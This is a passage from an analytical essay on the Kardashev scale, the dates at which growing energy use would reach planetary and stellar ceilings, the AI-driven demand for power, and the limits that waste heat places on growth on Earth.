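Ćirković defends the scale as a rough guide to what astronomers could detect. He says they need a way to sort possible targets before they have a theory of them, just as Linnaeus classified species a century before Darwin explained them. Matter in the universe is clumped into planets, stars and galaxies, which astronomers already study, and the types match these. He also argues that a single Type III civilisation would be a better target than a thousand, or perhaps a million, at our own level.

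The civilisations that would be easiest to detect are also the ones that observations have most nearly ruled out. The Milky Way's stars form and move as those of an ordinary spiral galaxy should, so Ćirković is confident that it contains no Type III civilisation. There could be any number of civilisations like ours nearby, but they would be very hard to see. He conjectures that the best compromise between detectability and likelihood is a little above Type II, a civilisation that controls several planetary systems. Kardashev also used the types to choose search targets. In a 1997 paper, *Cosmology and Civilizations*, he suggested looking for Type II structures in and around our Galaxy and for Type III at great distances, by the infrared light they would give off.

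Critics object that the scale treats bigger as better. Ćirković gives two examples from fiction. In Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, highly advanced people live as software in small, very efficient machines, which makes them nearly invisible. In the film *Forbidden Planet*, an extinct species has left an enormously powerful machine underground, where distant astronomers would not notice it. Other researchers have proposed ranking civilisations by how they travel and where they live, by the disasters they could survive, by information, or by their control of very small things. Ćirković replies that most of these scales are too complicated or measure something that astronomers could not see from afar.

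This seems right as an argument about detection. His argument is weaker when he treats the exceptions as too rare and bizarre to matter much, partly on the grounds that few writers have thought of any. The number of cases that novelists have imagined is very poor evidence of how often they occur. The defence also works only if older civilisations generally use more power. The closing chapter of Kaplan's book already contained the objection that this "energy" hypothesis extends the technical growth of the last 200 years indefinitely, as if no change of direction were possible.

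### Which readings are ceilings?

The figures for the types are reference points, and a civilisation's power use could be at, between or beyond any of them. Humanity passed Kardashev's Type I figure without meeting any obstacle, and nothing in physics changes at 10^16 W. Ćirković also writes that the scale "sets the limits to what is achievable, within the known laws of physics", which is too strong.

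Type III is not a limit either. Kardashev's figure of 4 × 10^37 W is 1.5 to 4.5 times modern estimates of the Milky Way's luminosity, so a civilisation that captured all our Galaxy's light would still fall short of it. The decimal scale puts Type III at 10^36 W, which is only a small part of that light. One could define a galactic limit as all the starlight of a particular galaxy, but Kardashev required only power use of about that size.

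Two readings of the types do describe limits. "All of a planet's sunlight" is the limit for a civilisation that lives on sunlight alone and collects it only at its planet, so fusion or collectors elsewhere in space would let it exceed this limit. "All of a star's light" is the Dyson limit, which holds for a civilisation that depends on one star and does not change how fast that star burns. Ćirković mentions that a civilisation might get around the Dyson limit by drawing energy from dark matter, the unseen mass that surrounds galaxies, if its particles turn out to annihilate one another. Such a civilisation would not need to live near stars.

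### Kardashev's argument that growth has no inner limit

In *On the Inevitability and the Possible Structures of Supercivilizations*, Kardashev (1985) described a civilisation by the mass of its constructions, the power it consumes and the information it stores, without using the three types. He assumed that only nature and scientific knowledge restrict how large these can become. He also assumed that civilisations have no internal limits, since they can resolve their conflicts and will always face problems that demand more activity.

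He offered a kind of proof, modelled on mathematical induction. Whatever mass, power and information a civilisation has, someone could recommend how to organise an activity with twice as much of each. To make this plausible, he pointed out that natural objects span a tremendous range of sizes. But induction works only if the step holds at every size, and this one fails once the resources for another doubling run out. Knowing how to double is also not a reason to do it, so the claim that civilisations would keep growing depends entirely on his assumption about endless problems.

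His example of a very large project was a rotating disc for a civilisation that controls a whole galaxy, with a trillion times the Sun's power and mass. If the disc radiates its waste heat from both faces at 300 K, the Stefan–Boltzmann law gives it a radius of about 39 light years. It would be 860 metres thick at the centre and turn once in about 2,600 years. Its power, about 4 × 10^38 W, is ten times his figure for Type III.

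Kardashev gave the complete colonisation of space by such civilisations a probability of zero, arguing that colonists should already have been on Earth and there is no evidence that they were. He gave a 60 percent probability, which he called subjective, to civilisations uniting across billions of light years and gathering in one compact object. He gave 30 percent to the same thing happening within clusters of galaxies or single galaxies, and 10 percent to self-destruction.

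## How long could energy use keep growing before it met each ceiling?

Nearly every date given for the Dyson limit comes from the formula t = ln(Pmax/P0)/r, where r is the growth rate of energy use. The table sets P0 to 20 TW and applies the formula to two ceilings, the 1.74 × 10^17 W of sunlight that reaches Earth and the 3.8 × 10^26 W that the Sun gives off.

| Growth rate | Doubling time (years) | Years to all sunlight reaching Earth | Years to the Dyson limit |
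|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 907 | 3,060 |
| 2% | 35 | 454 | 1,530 |
| 3% | 23 | 302 | 1,020 |
| 15% | 4.6 | 60 | 204 |

The formula compounds growth continuously, which makes a difference at 15 percent. If growth were instead 15 percent once a year, r would be ln(1.15) = 0.14, and energy use would reach the Dyson limit in 219 years rather than 204.

The Sun's output is about two billion times the sunlight reaching Earth, but at a constant growth rate, energy use would take only 3.4 times as long to reach the first as the second. Raising the rate from 1.0 to 1.1 percent a year would mean reaching the Sun's output 278 years sooner, a shift as large as a sixteenfold error in the Sun's luminosity would cause. Astronomers know the luminosity very precisely, but nobody knows the growth rate over the next century to within a percentage point.

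The time to reach each ceiling depends on the average growth rate over the whole period, so growth doesn't have to be steady. Starting from 20 TW, energy use would have to double 13 times to equal the sunlight reaching Earth and 44 times to equal the Sun's total output. A civilisation that alternated between a century of two percent annual growth and a century of none would reach each ceiling at about the same time as one growing at a steady one percent.

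### The record so far

Energy use about doubled in the nineteenth century, from roughly 0.6 TW in 1800 (K = 0.58) to roughly 1.3 TW in 1900 (K = 0.61). In the series Gurovich used, it rose from 4.95 TW in 1965 to 20.16 TW in 2024. It grew 2.0 percent in 2024, according to the World Economic Forum (2026). The IEA puts growth in 2025 at 1.3 percent, just below the 1.4 percent average of the previous decade.

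| Period | Average growth per year | Years from 20 TW to the Dyson limit at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1900 | about 0.7% | about 4,400 |
| 1900–1965 | about 2.1% | about 1,450 |
| 1965–2024 | 2.4% | about 1,280 |
| Decade before 2025 | 1.4% | about 2,180 |

The first two rows are approximate because they use rounded K values. Other estimates of postwar growth are lower. Nachtrieb and Smith, for example, give 2.14 percent a year for 1964 to 2024. Depending on which period of the past two centuries sets the growth rate, energy use would reach the Dyson limit in 1,300 to 4,400 years.

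Some forecasters have tried to improve on extending a single growth rate. In 2022, Jonathan Jiang of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and his colleagues forecast that humanity would reach Type I, which they set at 10^16 W, by 2371. According to Centauri Dreams, they criticised simple exponential models as "overly simplified and somewhat optimistic". They projected fossil fuels, nuclear power and renewables separately, and allowed for climate policy and for the constraints that had limited each source in the past.

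Their result is more optimistic than the simple models, though. Going from the 19 TW they took for 2018 to 10^16 W by 2371 requires average growth of 1.8 percent a year for 353 years. Gray's exponential model, with growth of one percent a year, gave 2654. If energy use kept growing at the recent decade's rate of 1.4 percent a year, it would reach 10^16 W in about 2466. Detailed knowledge of coal and nuclear policy probably improves the forecast for a few decades, but most of the 353 years lie beyond any policy now in place, where the result depends on the growth rate the model assumes.

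### What sixty years of data can settle

In April 2026, Gurovich compared how well three curves fit annual world energy use from 1965 to 2024: exponential growth at Kardashev's one percent a year, exponential growth at the best-fitting rate, and a straight line.

The one percent curve starts at 4.95 TW in 1965 and reaches only about 9 TW in 2024, less than half the real figure. Gurovich estimated the best rate with a standard sampling method, which tries many rates and keeps each in proportion to how well it matches the data. The result was 2.01 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from 1.94 to 2.08.

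The straight line, which rises 0.244 TW a year, and the two percent exponential each account for 98.7 percent of the variation in the data. Gurovich also estimated how well each would predict new data from the same period. The line scored 5.5 points better, but the standard error of that difference was about 18, so the comparison doesn't show which is better.

If exponential growth continued, energy use would reach the Sun's output in about the year 3547. With linear growth, it would match the sunlight falling on Earth after about 710,000 years and the Sun's output after 1.6 × 10^15 years, which is more than 100,000 times the age of the universe. When the Sun runs out of hydrogen in its core, some five billion years from now, linear growth would have humanity using about three millionths of its output.

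Gurovich calls this "Kardashev's Conundrum". Two descriptions fit the data well, but one gives an absurd date and physical limits rule out the other as a lasting trend. One reason is that the waste heat would make Earth uninhabitable within about a thousand years. The paper's title refers to the "Statistical Falsification of Exponential Energy Growth".

That title is stronger than the statistics support. The data rule out constant growth of one percent a year between 1965 and 2024, but Kardashev never said that energy use was growing at that rate. Gurovich points out that the 1964 paper also mentions a projection of three to four percent for the following sixty years, and that Kardashev chose one percent as a cautious long-run figure. An exponential with its growth rate fitted to the data passes the same tests as the straight line. Gurovich sets it aside because of waste heat and finite resources,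 which may be good reasons but aren't results of the curve-fitting.

Two more of the paper's arguments are weak. Gurovich objects that energy use fell in some years, such as 2009 and 2020, which a curve that always rises cannot reproduce. Neither can a rising straight line, and a trend need not match every year. Gurovich also argues that good years tend to follow good years, and bad years bad ones, whereas in the simplest random version of exponential growth each year's growth is independent of the last. This counts against that simple version, but an exponential trend with recessions that last several years would produce the same pattern.

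If energy use kept rising by 0.244 TW a year, humanity would never reach Type II. The projected wait of 10^15 years is absurd only if a civilisation has to reach Type II eventually.

Gurovich's main caution is that the data cover one civilisation over six decades. That is about two of the 44 doublings to the Dyson limit, and over two doublings a line and a gentle exponential look much alike. The interval around 2.01 percent is also too narrow, as Gurovich concedes, because the years are not independent. The method of counting energy matters more. When Gurovich counted nuclear and renewable electricity by the fuel it would take to replace it, the best rate fell to 1.85 percent, well outside the stated interval.

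Newer figures are closer to the line than to the exponential. An exponential at 2.01 percent would have added about 0.41 TW in 2025, while the IEA's growth rate for that year implies about 0.27 TW. If both curves start from the 2024 level, the line reaches 26.5 TW in 2050 and the exponential 34 TW, so data from the next few decades should show which fits better. Even then, the better fit would describe only the period from 1965 to 2050. Growth sped up between the nineteenth century and the twentieth, and someone who fitted a curve to the years 1800 to 1860 could not have foreseen it.

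(Gurovich's own remedy is to stop measuring civilisations in watts and divide their power by the computing rate of the Bitcoin network, giving a scale in joules per hash.)

### Five limits and an AI growth rate

Robert Nachtrieb of MIT's Sloan business school and Steven Smith of Blue Origin, a rocket company, start from the opposite expectation, that growth is about to speed up. In their paper, also from April 2026, they conclude that if AI-driven growth continues, collecting solar power in space is "the obvious next step". Blue Origin would presumably benefit if people agreed, although anyone can check the arithmetic.

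They work out the time to five limits, starting from energy demand of 633 EJ a year, or 20 TW.

| Limit | What happens | Years at 1% | Years at 3% | Years at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight on Earth | Demand equals all the sunlight reaching the planet | 907 | 302 | 60 |
| "Kelvin limit" | Waste heat brings Earth's surface to 100 °C | 1,000 | 333 | 67 |
| Fuel on Earth | Fusion has used up the oceans' deuterium | 1,930 | 680 | 147 |
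| "Dyson limit" | Demand equals the Sun's output | 3,060 | 1,020 | 204 |
| "Asimov limit" | Growth would require expanding faster than light | 4,360 | 1,340 | 237 |

The deuterium row shows most clearly how quickly exponential growth can use up a large stock. Seawater contains about 33 grams of deuterium per cubic metre, and the oceans hold 1.386 billion cubic kilometres of water, so they contain 2.27 × 10^19 moles of deuterium. Complete fusion would release 694 gigajoules per mole, or 1.58 × 10^13 EJ in total. That would meet today's demand for 25 billion years, far longer than the Sun will last. If demand grew by one percent a year, the deuterium would last 1,930 years, and at 15 percent it would last 147.

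Nobody could burn the fuel that fast on Earth. At 15 percent growth, demand in the final year would be about 7.5 × 10^22 W, some 430,000 times the sunlight reaching the planet. Earth's surface would have to be at about 7,100 K to radiate that much, hotter than the surface of the Sun. The Kelvin limit comes 80 years earlier.

The 15 percent is the annual growth in AI's demand for power over the last five years, according to Nachtrieb and Smith. They report that this demand has grown by 12.7 percent a year since 2015, while world electricity use has recently grown by about three percent a year. They estimate that AI used 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024 and project that it will consume as much as all other uses combined by about 2050. At the growth rates they report, this would happen closer to 2059.

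In one simulation, AI's energy demand grows by 15 percent a year and all other demand by two percent. Rising demand triggers orders for mines, reactors and solar panels, which take time to build and eventually wear out. As coal, oil, gas and uranium run down, solar power and fusion take over. Panels cover the Earth's surface by about 2100, and fusion carries on alone until the deuterium runs out in 2200. Slower growth delays these events without changing their order.

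Nachtrieb and Smith list several things that might slow AI's growth before then. Electricity could become too expensive for AI services to be profitable. Chips and software could become more efficient. The industry could shift from training models, which takes enormous bursts of power, to running them, which takes far less per task. Developers could also run short of good human-written text, possibly by 2032. None of these slows growth in the simulation, because both growth rates are fixed inputs. Waste heat doesn't slow it either, so the simulated world keeps burning deuterium long after the heat would have boiled its oceans.

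### Data centres and the rest of the energy system

The 15 percent rate is about right for data centres. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, they used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17 percent more than the year before, and use in centres that specialise in AI rose by 50 percent. The agency expects 950 TWh in 2030, which means growth of about 14 percent a year until then. (The 1.5 percent share that Nachtrieb and Smith attribute to AI in 2024 matches the IEA's figure for all data centres, including those that do no AI work.)

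Data centres contribute little to the growth in total energy demand. World electricity use was 28,600 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*, so data centres used 1.7 percent of it. Their share of all energy supply was about 0.3 percent. They added roughly 0.25 EJ to world energy use in 2025, out of a total increase of about 9 EJ. Even if each unit of electricity took three units of fuel to produce, data centres would account for less than a tenth of the increase. In the United States, however, they made up half of the growth in electricity use.

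The agency expects electricity demand to grow by 3.6 percent in 2026 and 3.8 percent in 2027, faster than the 3 percent of 2025 but far below 15 percent. The longer outlook is similar. According to Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Report*, the agency expects world electricity use to nearly double by 2050. If AI used as much electricity as all other users combined by then, as Nachtrieb and Smith project, the total would have to be more than four times today's.

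The small size of data centres today makes little difference over centuries of growth. If their energy use grew by 15 percent a year from 485 TWh, while all other energy use grew by 1.4 percent, data centres would overtake everything else in about 44 years. They alone would then be using 38 TW, nearly twice what humanity uses now. They would reach the Dyson limit about 243 years from the start. Nachtrieb and Smith's table applies 15 percent growth to all energy use from the start, which gives 204 years, about 40 years sooner.

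Whether the 15 percent growth could last matters much more. Nachtrieb and Smith have about five years of growth at that rate and would need more than two centuries of it. The IEA's evidence on what might slow it is mixed. The energy an AI system needs for a given task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but total use has kept rising because people use AI more and for heavier work. Generating video, reasoning at length or acting as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply. So efficiency hasn't slowed growth much so far, and a shift from training models to running them may not either.

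Supply shortages and financing look like stronger limits, at least for this decade. The IEA reports intense competition for grid connections, gas turbines and chips, and expects a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need to last at least until the end of 2027. It also notes that technology companies can no longer fund all the investment themselves, so the pace of building depends on the returns financial markets expect. Because of these bottlenecks, it thinks very fast growth is less likely before 2030, though it sees room for higher demand afterwards.

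AI could also raise energy use indirectly, by making the whole economy grow faster. The IEA estimates that this would make world energy demand in 2035 only one to four percent higher. Its model adds up productivity gains task by task, and most of the gains are in office work in rich countries, where extra output needs relatively little energy. The IEA also estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save 13 EJ a year by 2035 if people adopted them widely. That is nearly four times the electricity it expects data centres to use in 2030.

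### If machines could build their own workforce

The IEA's estimate leaves out the possibility that AI takes over physical work as well. The research organisation Forethought argued in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that AI and robots could make industry double much faster than it does now. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, has since tried to estimate how fast in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He assumes an AI that can do any work a person can do, at a competitive cost, and wrote in August 2026 that current systems were not close to that.

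Binder argues that the supply of workers limits physical production today. Building a second car factory is pointless if nobody is available to staff it, so rich economies consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest replacing what has worn out. If factories could make robots to staff other factories, it would pay to reinvest far more.

To work out how fast such an economy could grow, Binder used the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and tables of the buildings and machines each industry owns. The mathematician John von Neumann had shown how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy of this kind can expand. For example, if a one-product economy needs machinery worth 1.4 years of output to produce one year's output, and turns everything it makes into more machinery, its stock of machinery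 grows at a rate of 1/1.4, or about 0.7 a year, and doubles in roughly twelve months.

With the real tables, Binder also gets a doubling time of about a year, or somewhat under two years after allowing for construction delays. If people consumed half the output, the doubling time would be 20 months. Growth would start more slowly, because today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. In his model of the transition, electricity generation doubles in about four years and then again in another two. An economy that burned no fossil fuels would double in closer to two years than one.

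Binder expects the obvious obstacles to delay this growth more than prevent it. If one task in twenty still needed a person, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of people, because everyone else could move to that task. Mining is only about one percent of output, so more expensive ore would not slow growth much, although cheap oil would run out. Governments could forbid the robots, but Binder thinks some country would always allow them and become much richer. The podcast summary in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* includes the same point about competition and also mentions thermodynamic limits on the speed of physical growth.

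Evidence supports Binder's method only over short periods. In 1945 Wassily Leontief, the economist who invented input-output tables, used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Going from present energy use to all of Earth's sunlight would take thirteen doublings, which would multiply the economy several thousandfold. Nobody has tested fixed recipes for steel and concrete over a range close to that, and Binder himself expects the assumption of unchanging technology to fail within a few doublings. His calculation is best read as an estimate of how fast such growth might begin.

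Doubling every year is a continuous growth rate of 69 percent. If energy use grew as fast as output, it would reach the sunlight falling on Earth in 13 years and the Sun's total output in 44. Binder does not forecast this, and his figures do not support such a forecast. But even a short burst of this growth would change the dates. If energy use doubled every year for ten years, it would rise about a thousandfold to 20,000 TW. If it then went back to growing by one percent a year, the Dyson limit would still be about 2,360 years away, but energy use would pass the sunlight falling on Earth in only about 215.

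## Would waste heat stop growth on Earth first?

If energy use on Earth kept growing, waste heat would make the planet too hot to live on before people used as much power as Earth receives from sunlight. At one or two percent growth a year, the planet would become too hot within a few centuries. The date also depends on the energy source, because some sources add more heat than others.

### A simple energy balance

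Today's 20 TW of energy use adds 0.039 watts of heat per square metre (W/m²) when spread evenly over Earth's surface of 5.1 × 10^14 square metres. Sunlight averages 340 W/m² over the same area, a quarter of the 1,361 W/m² that hits a surface facing the Sun, because a sphere has four times the area of the disc it presents to the light. Earth reflects about 30 percent of the sunlight and absorbs the other 238 W/m², roughly 6,000 times the heat that people add.

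The planet's temperature settles where it radiates as much as it takes in. If F is the heat from energy use in W/m², the balance is

e × σ × T^4 = 238 + F

where T is the average surface temperature, now about 288 K (15 °C), and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. The factor e, about 0.61, represents the greenhouse effect: the surface radiates 390 W/m², but only 238 W/m² escapes to space. If e and the reflected share of sunlight stay the same, then

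T = 288 × (1 + F/238)^(1/4)

For small F, each extra watt per square metre warms the surface by about 0.3 K.

| Energy use | Heat (W/m²) | Warming | Year reached at 1% growth | Year reached at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today, 20 TW | 0.039 | 0.01 K | – | – |
| 100 times today | 3.9 | 1.2 K | 2485 | 2254 |
| 1,000 times today | 39 | 11 K | 2715 | 2369 |

The true warming would probably be greater, because e and the reflected share would change. Warmer air holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas, and melting ice exposes darker ground and sea. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would trap about 3.9 W/m², the same as the heat from 100 times today's energy use. Climate scientists' central estimate for the resulting warming is about 3 K, not 1.2 K.

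The full warming would also come later than the dates in the table, which show when energy use reaches each level. Warming all the world's seawater by 11 K would take about as much heat as people would release while their energy use grew at one percent a year to 1,000 times today's level.

Some cities already give off heat at these rates. Li, Varquez and colleagues (2026) report in *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* that the heat ranges from a few W/m² in suburbs to several hundred in dense city centres. They also describe an 1878 estimate by a writer named Eaton that London's coal gave off about 12 W/m², enough to warm the air by 1.2 K an hour. At that rate, London would have become some 30 K hotter than the countryside in a day. It didn't, so something must have carried most of the heat away. Wind can cool a city in this way, but not a whole planet. At 1,000 times today's energy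 use, the whole surface of the Earth, oceans included, would give off three times as much heat per square metre as Eaton's London.

### How hot is too hot?

In *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion* (1975), the German astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner thought that warming Earth by more than about 1 °C would severely change sea level, clouds and rainfall. One degree is about 0.3 percent of 300 K, and radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, so he allowed waste heat equal to 1.2 percent of incoming sunlight. That came to 2.1 × 10^15 W, or 317 times the world's energy use at the time. He calculated that energy use growing by seven percent a year would reach this limit in 82 years, around 2054.

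His limit is about a quarter higher than the simple balance gives for 1 K of warming, partly because he compared the extra heat with all incoming sunlight, not just the part Earth absorbs. His growth rate caused a much larger error. He took it from Western economies during a period of fast growth. If world energy use had grown at that rate from 1972, it would have reached about 250 TW in 2024. Starting from 20 TW, growth of two percent a year would reach his limit in about 2257.

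Dutil and Dumas (2007), in *Sustainability*, chose a stricter limit of 1 W/m², which they called arbitrary. They equated it with 127 TW and expected growth of two percent a year to reach it within a century. But they got 127 TW by using the area of the disc that Earth presents to the Sun. Earth's whole surface is four times as large, so 1 W/m² over all of it is 510 TW. The fourfold difference adds 69 years at their growth rate, so energy use growing from their starting point of 17 TW in 2010 would reach the limit in about 2180.

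Greenhouse gases were already trapping about 1.6 W/m², according to the United Nations climate panel's 2007 report. Today's waste heat is a fortieth of that. Burning coal, oil and gas warms the Earth mainly through the carbon dioxide it leaves in the air. Waste heat would become the main problem only if energy use grew enormously without fossil fuels.

Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, updated von Hoerner's calculation with energy data up to 2015 and asked how much warming people could physically survive. People overheat when the air is too hot and humid to carry away their body heat. From earlier research on heat stress, Mullan and Haqq-Misra took a limit of about 7 K of average warming, which applies mainly to the tropics, and about 12 K for the planet as a whole. Using an energy balance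 like the one above, they found that using 1.2 × 10^16 W from fuel would cause 7 K of warming, and 2.2 × 10^16 W would cause 12 K.

They projected the dates at growth rates of 2 percent (the average since 1975), 2.6 percent (the average since 1850) and 7 percent (von Hoerner's rate).

| Growth rate | 10^16 W, where heating becomes important | 12 K, energy from fuel | 12 K, energy from sunlight on the ground | Use equals all sunlight reaching Earth |
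|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2330 | 2370 | 2430 | 2470 |
| 2.6% | 2260 | 2290 | 2330 | 2370 |
| 7% | 2100 | 2120 | 2130 | 2150 |

If energy use grows two percent a year, 40 years pass between when waste heat starts to matter and when it has caused 12 K of warming. A civilisation that waited until it noticed the problem would have little time to respond.

The 12 K limit is very lenient, because it is an estimate of what human bodies can stand and leaves out the rest of nature. Mullan and Haqq-Misra acknowledge that 7 K of warming could force billions of people to leave the tropics, and they cite an estimate that 5 K would cut yields of crops like wheat by about half. Their calculation also holds e and the reflected share of sunlight constant. If each W/m² of waste heat caused as much warming as is usually estimated for carbon dioxide, the planet would warm by 12 K at roughly 400 times today's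 energy use instead of 1,100 times, or about 50 years sooner at two percent growth.

But the choice of temperature limit changes the date only modestly. In the simple balance, 12 K of warming takes about 13 times as much power as 1 K, or 128 more years of growth at two percent a year. Nachtrieb and Smith set their limit at the boiling of the oceans, which they estimate is about 1,000 years away at one percent annual growth. At that rate, warming would reach 12 K about 300 years earlier.

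### Why the source of energy matters

Von Hoerner described his limit as independent of the energy source. This is true of fuels, and of power beamed down from satellites collecting sunlight that would have missed the Earth. But wind and water power add almost no heat, because sunlight drives them and their energy would have turned into heat anyway.

A solar panel on the ground adds heat only by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected. Suppose 100 W of sunlight falls on a patch of desert that reflects 30 W and absorbs 70 W. A panel there might reflect 10 W and turn 20 W into electricity. The site now absorbs 90 W, so the panel has added 20 W of heat, equal to the electricity it supplies. The same panel over dark sea that also reflects 10 W would add none. A panel that converted 60 percent of the light would add 20 W in the desert for 60 W of electricity. Per watt of electricity,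 ground-based solar power can therefore add anywhere from almost no heat to about as much as a perfectly efficient fusion plant. A real fusion plant would add more, because it would also lose heat in generating its electricity.

Mullan and Haqq-Misra modelled the solar case with perfectly black collectors that turn all the light they catch into useful power. In their model, Earth warms by 12 K when the collectors cover about 40 percent of its surface and supply 6.9 × 10^16 W. That is three times the limit for fuel, but energy use growing at two percent a year would go from the lower limit to the higher one in about 60 years.

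They also considered collectors that reflect as much light as the ground they replace. These would not warm the planet at all, and could supply up to 1.2 × 10^17 W, but only by covering the entire Earth. At growth rates of 2 to 2.6 percent, that would happen between 2350 and 2460. (These figures are upper bounds, since clouds and air do most of Earth's reflecting and panels on the ground cannot catch that light.)

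If a civilisation used all the sunlight that reaches Earth, 1.74 × 10^17 W (K = 1.12), Earth would absorb 340 W/m² instead of 238, and a simple energy balance gives an average temperature of 42 °C. The real outcome would be far worse because of how water vapour behaves at high temperatures.

### The runaway greenhouse

As the air gets warmer and wetter, water vapour blocks more of the infrared light from the surface. Eventually only the upper atmosphere can radiate to space, and its output levels off at about 282 W/m² however hot the surface becomes. A planet that absorbs more than this keeps warming until its oceans have evaporated, a process called the runaway greenhouse.

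Leconte, Forget and colleagues (2013), in *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets*, studied when a runaway greenhouse would start by running a three-dimensional climate model with gradually stronger sunlight. The model settled at a stable temperature until incoming sunlight, averaged over the surface, rose from 341 to about 375 W/m². Above that, it did not stabilise. Dry air over the subtropics delayed the runaway because it let more infrared escape than fully moist air would. One-dimensional models, which treat the atmosphere as a single column, leave out these dry regions and put the threshold lower.

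The team was studying the slow brightening of the Sun, but their result also gives a rough limit for waste heat. Earth would absorb about 70 percent of the extra 34 W/m² of sunlight, or 24 W/m², equal to the heat from about 600 times today's energy use. Energy use would reach that level in 640 years at one percent annual growth, or 320 years at two percent. This suggests that the 12 K limit for fuel, at 1,100 times today's use, may lie beyond the runaway threshold. The comparison is approximate because sunlight is strongest in the tropics by day, whereas people would release heat day and night, mostly on land.

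A different danger, the gradual loss of Earth's water, could begin much earlier. If enough water vapour reaches the stratosphere, ultraviolet light splits it and the hydrogen escapes to space. *Climate Sensitivity to Carbon Dioxide and Moist Greenhouse threshold of Earth-like planets* (2019) cites one-dimensional simulations in which this "moist greenhouse" starts with only 1.5 percent more sunlight, equivalent to the heat from about 90 times today's energy use. In the three-dimensional model of Leconte and colleagues, however, the stratosphere stayed too cold and dry for this to happen. At one percent growth a year, energy use would take about 190 years to cross the sevenfold gap between the two thresholds.

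### Moving industry off the planet

Economists have begun to include waste heat in their models of growth. Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, focus on waste heat to try to settle a long dispute between natural scientists and economists over whether finite resources limit growth. Curtis and Lugauer (2025), in *Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*, built a model in which waste heat damages production, and found that an economy can grow indefinitely only if people deal with the heat.

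People could use the energy off Earth instead. If they capped energy use on Earth at 510 TW, or 1 W/m² of its surface, total use growing at two percent a year would reach the cap in 162 years, and all further growth would have to take place in space. When total use reached 20,000 TW, 97 percent of it would be off the planet. At the Dyson limit, Earth's share would be about one part in 750 billion.

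Goods made in space could still come down to Earth, but slowing them from orbital speed releases heat, about 1 TW for every billion tonnes a year from low orbit. Sending information down adds almost no heat, so computing is an obvious candidate to move to space early. Nachtrieb and Smith report that SpaceX has applied for permission to launch a constellation of AI data centres, and that its application mentions the transition to a Type II civilisation.

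Data centres in orbit would need large radiators. A flat panel at 300 K radiates at most 918 W per square metre of panel, counting both sides. All the world's data centres used an average of about 55 gigawatts in 2025, which would take at least 60 square kilometres of such panels. One terawatt would take about 1,100 square kilometres. This is physically possible, and the difficulty is launching or building so much equipment.

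### Reflecting more sunlight

People could also offset waste heat by blocking some sunlight with fine particles in the upper atmosphere or mirrors in space. Offsetting the heat from 100 times today's energy use would require blocking 1.6 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth. To block that much, mirrors between the Earth and the Sun would need a total area of at least two million square kilometres. At 1,000 times today's use, the share would be 16 percent and the area about 21 million square kilometres, which is larger than South America.

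Blocking sunlight can offset waste heat only until there is no sunlight left to block. Waste heat would then equal the 238 W/m² of sunlight that Earth now absorbs, and energy use would be 1.2 × 10^17 W, about 6,000 times today's. At one percent annual growth, that would happen in about 870 years, only 180 years after energy use reached 1,000 times today's. The planet would by then be dark, and plants would need artificial light. Mullan and Haqq-Misra add that any such scheme would also need power, which would add to the heat.

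Removing greenhouse gases as well would let more heat escape. But even with no greenhouse effect, a surface at 288 K radiates only 390 W/m², or 2 × 10^17 W for the whole planet. That is about 10,000 times today's energy use, a level that growth of one percent a year would reach in 920 years. Radiating that much at 288 K would also require removing the water vapour from the air.

Very hot radiators could in principle let a civilisation exceed this figure. A surface at 600 K gives off about 19 times as much heat per square metre as one at 288 K. But moving heat from 288 K to 600 K takes at least 1.08 joules of work for every joule moved, so the radiators would have to get rid of more than twice as much heat. They would also have to stand above most of the atmosphere, which would otherwise absorb much of the heat they gave off. A civilisation that could build them on this scale could probably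 move its industry into space.

### Living in cooled habitats

Mullan and Haqq-Misra suggest that people could avoid heat stress by living entirely indoors. Cooling the rooms would not be the hardest part, because an ideal heat pump needs only about 11 joules of work to remove 100 joules of heat from a building kept at 25 °C when it is 57 °C outside. Real machines use several times as much work, all of which adds to the heat outside.

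They thought that a civilisation living this way could go on until it used all the sunlight reaching Earth, in 2470 at two percent growth. That is only 100 years after it would have reached 12 K of warming with energy from fuel. The estimate also assumes that Earth would settle at a new temperature. A planet absorbing 340 W/m² would take in far more than the 282 W/m² that a moist atmosphere can radiate, so its oceans would start to evaporate, and the habitats would eventually have to survive under a hot atmosphere of steam. They would also have to hold all the farms and any wildlife that people wanted to keep. Living in them would be much like living in space, except that cooling would be harder.

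### Stopping or leaving

All these measures leave a growing civilisation with the choice Mullan and Haqq-Misra describe, to stop increasing its energy use on Earth or to increase it elsewhere. In their example of stopping, energy use levels off at 63 TW, about three times today's. The waste heat would then be 0.12 W/m², which would warm the planet by less than a tenth of a degree. If growth continued instead, they estimate that humanity would have to become fully spacefaring by about 2500. They also suggest building a Dyson swarm early and leaving the Earth alone, which would protect its ecosystems until the swarm began to block their sunlight.

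Von Hoerner did not think that leaving Earth would solve the problem of growth. He calculated that humanity would need the Sun's entire output within 450 years if its energy use grew seven percent a year. At one percent a year, fuel use on Earth would cause 12 K of warming in about 700 years, and humanity would reach the Dyson limit in 3,060 years. At two percent, the warming would take 350 years and reaching the limit would take 1,530.

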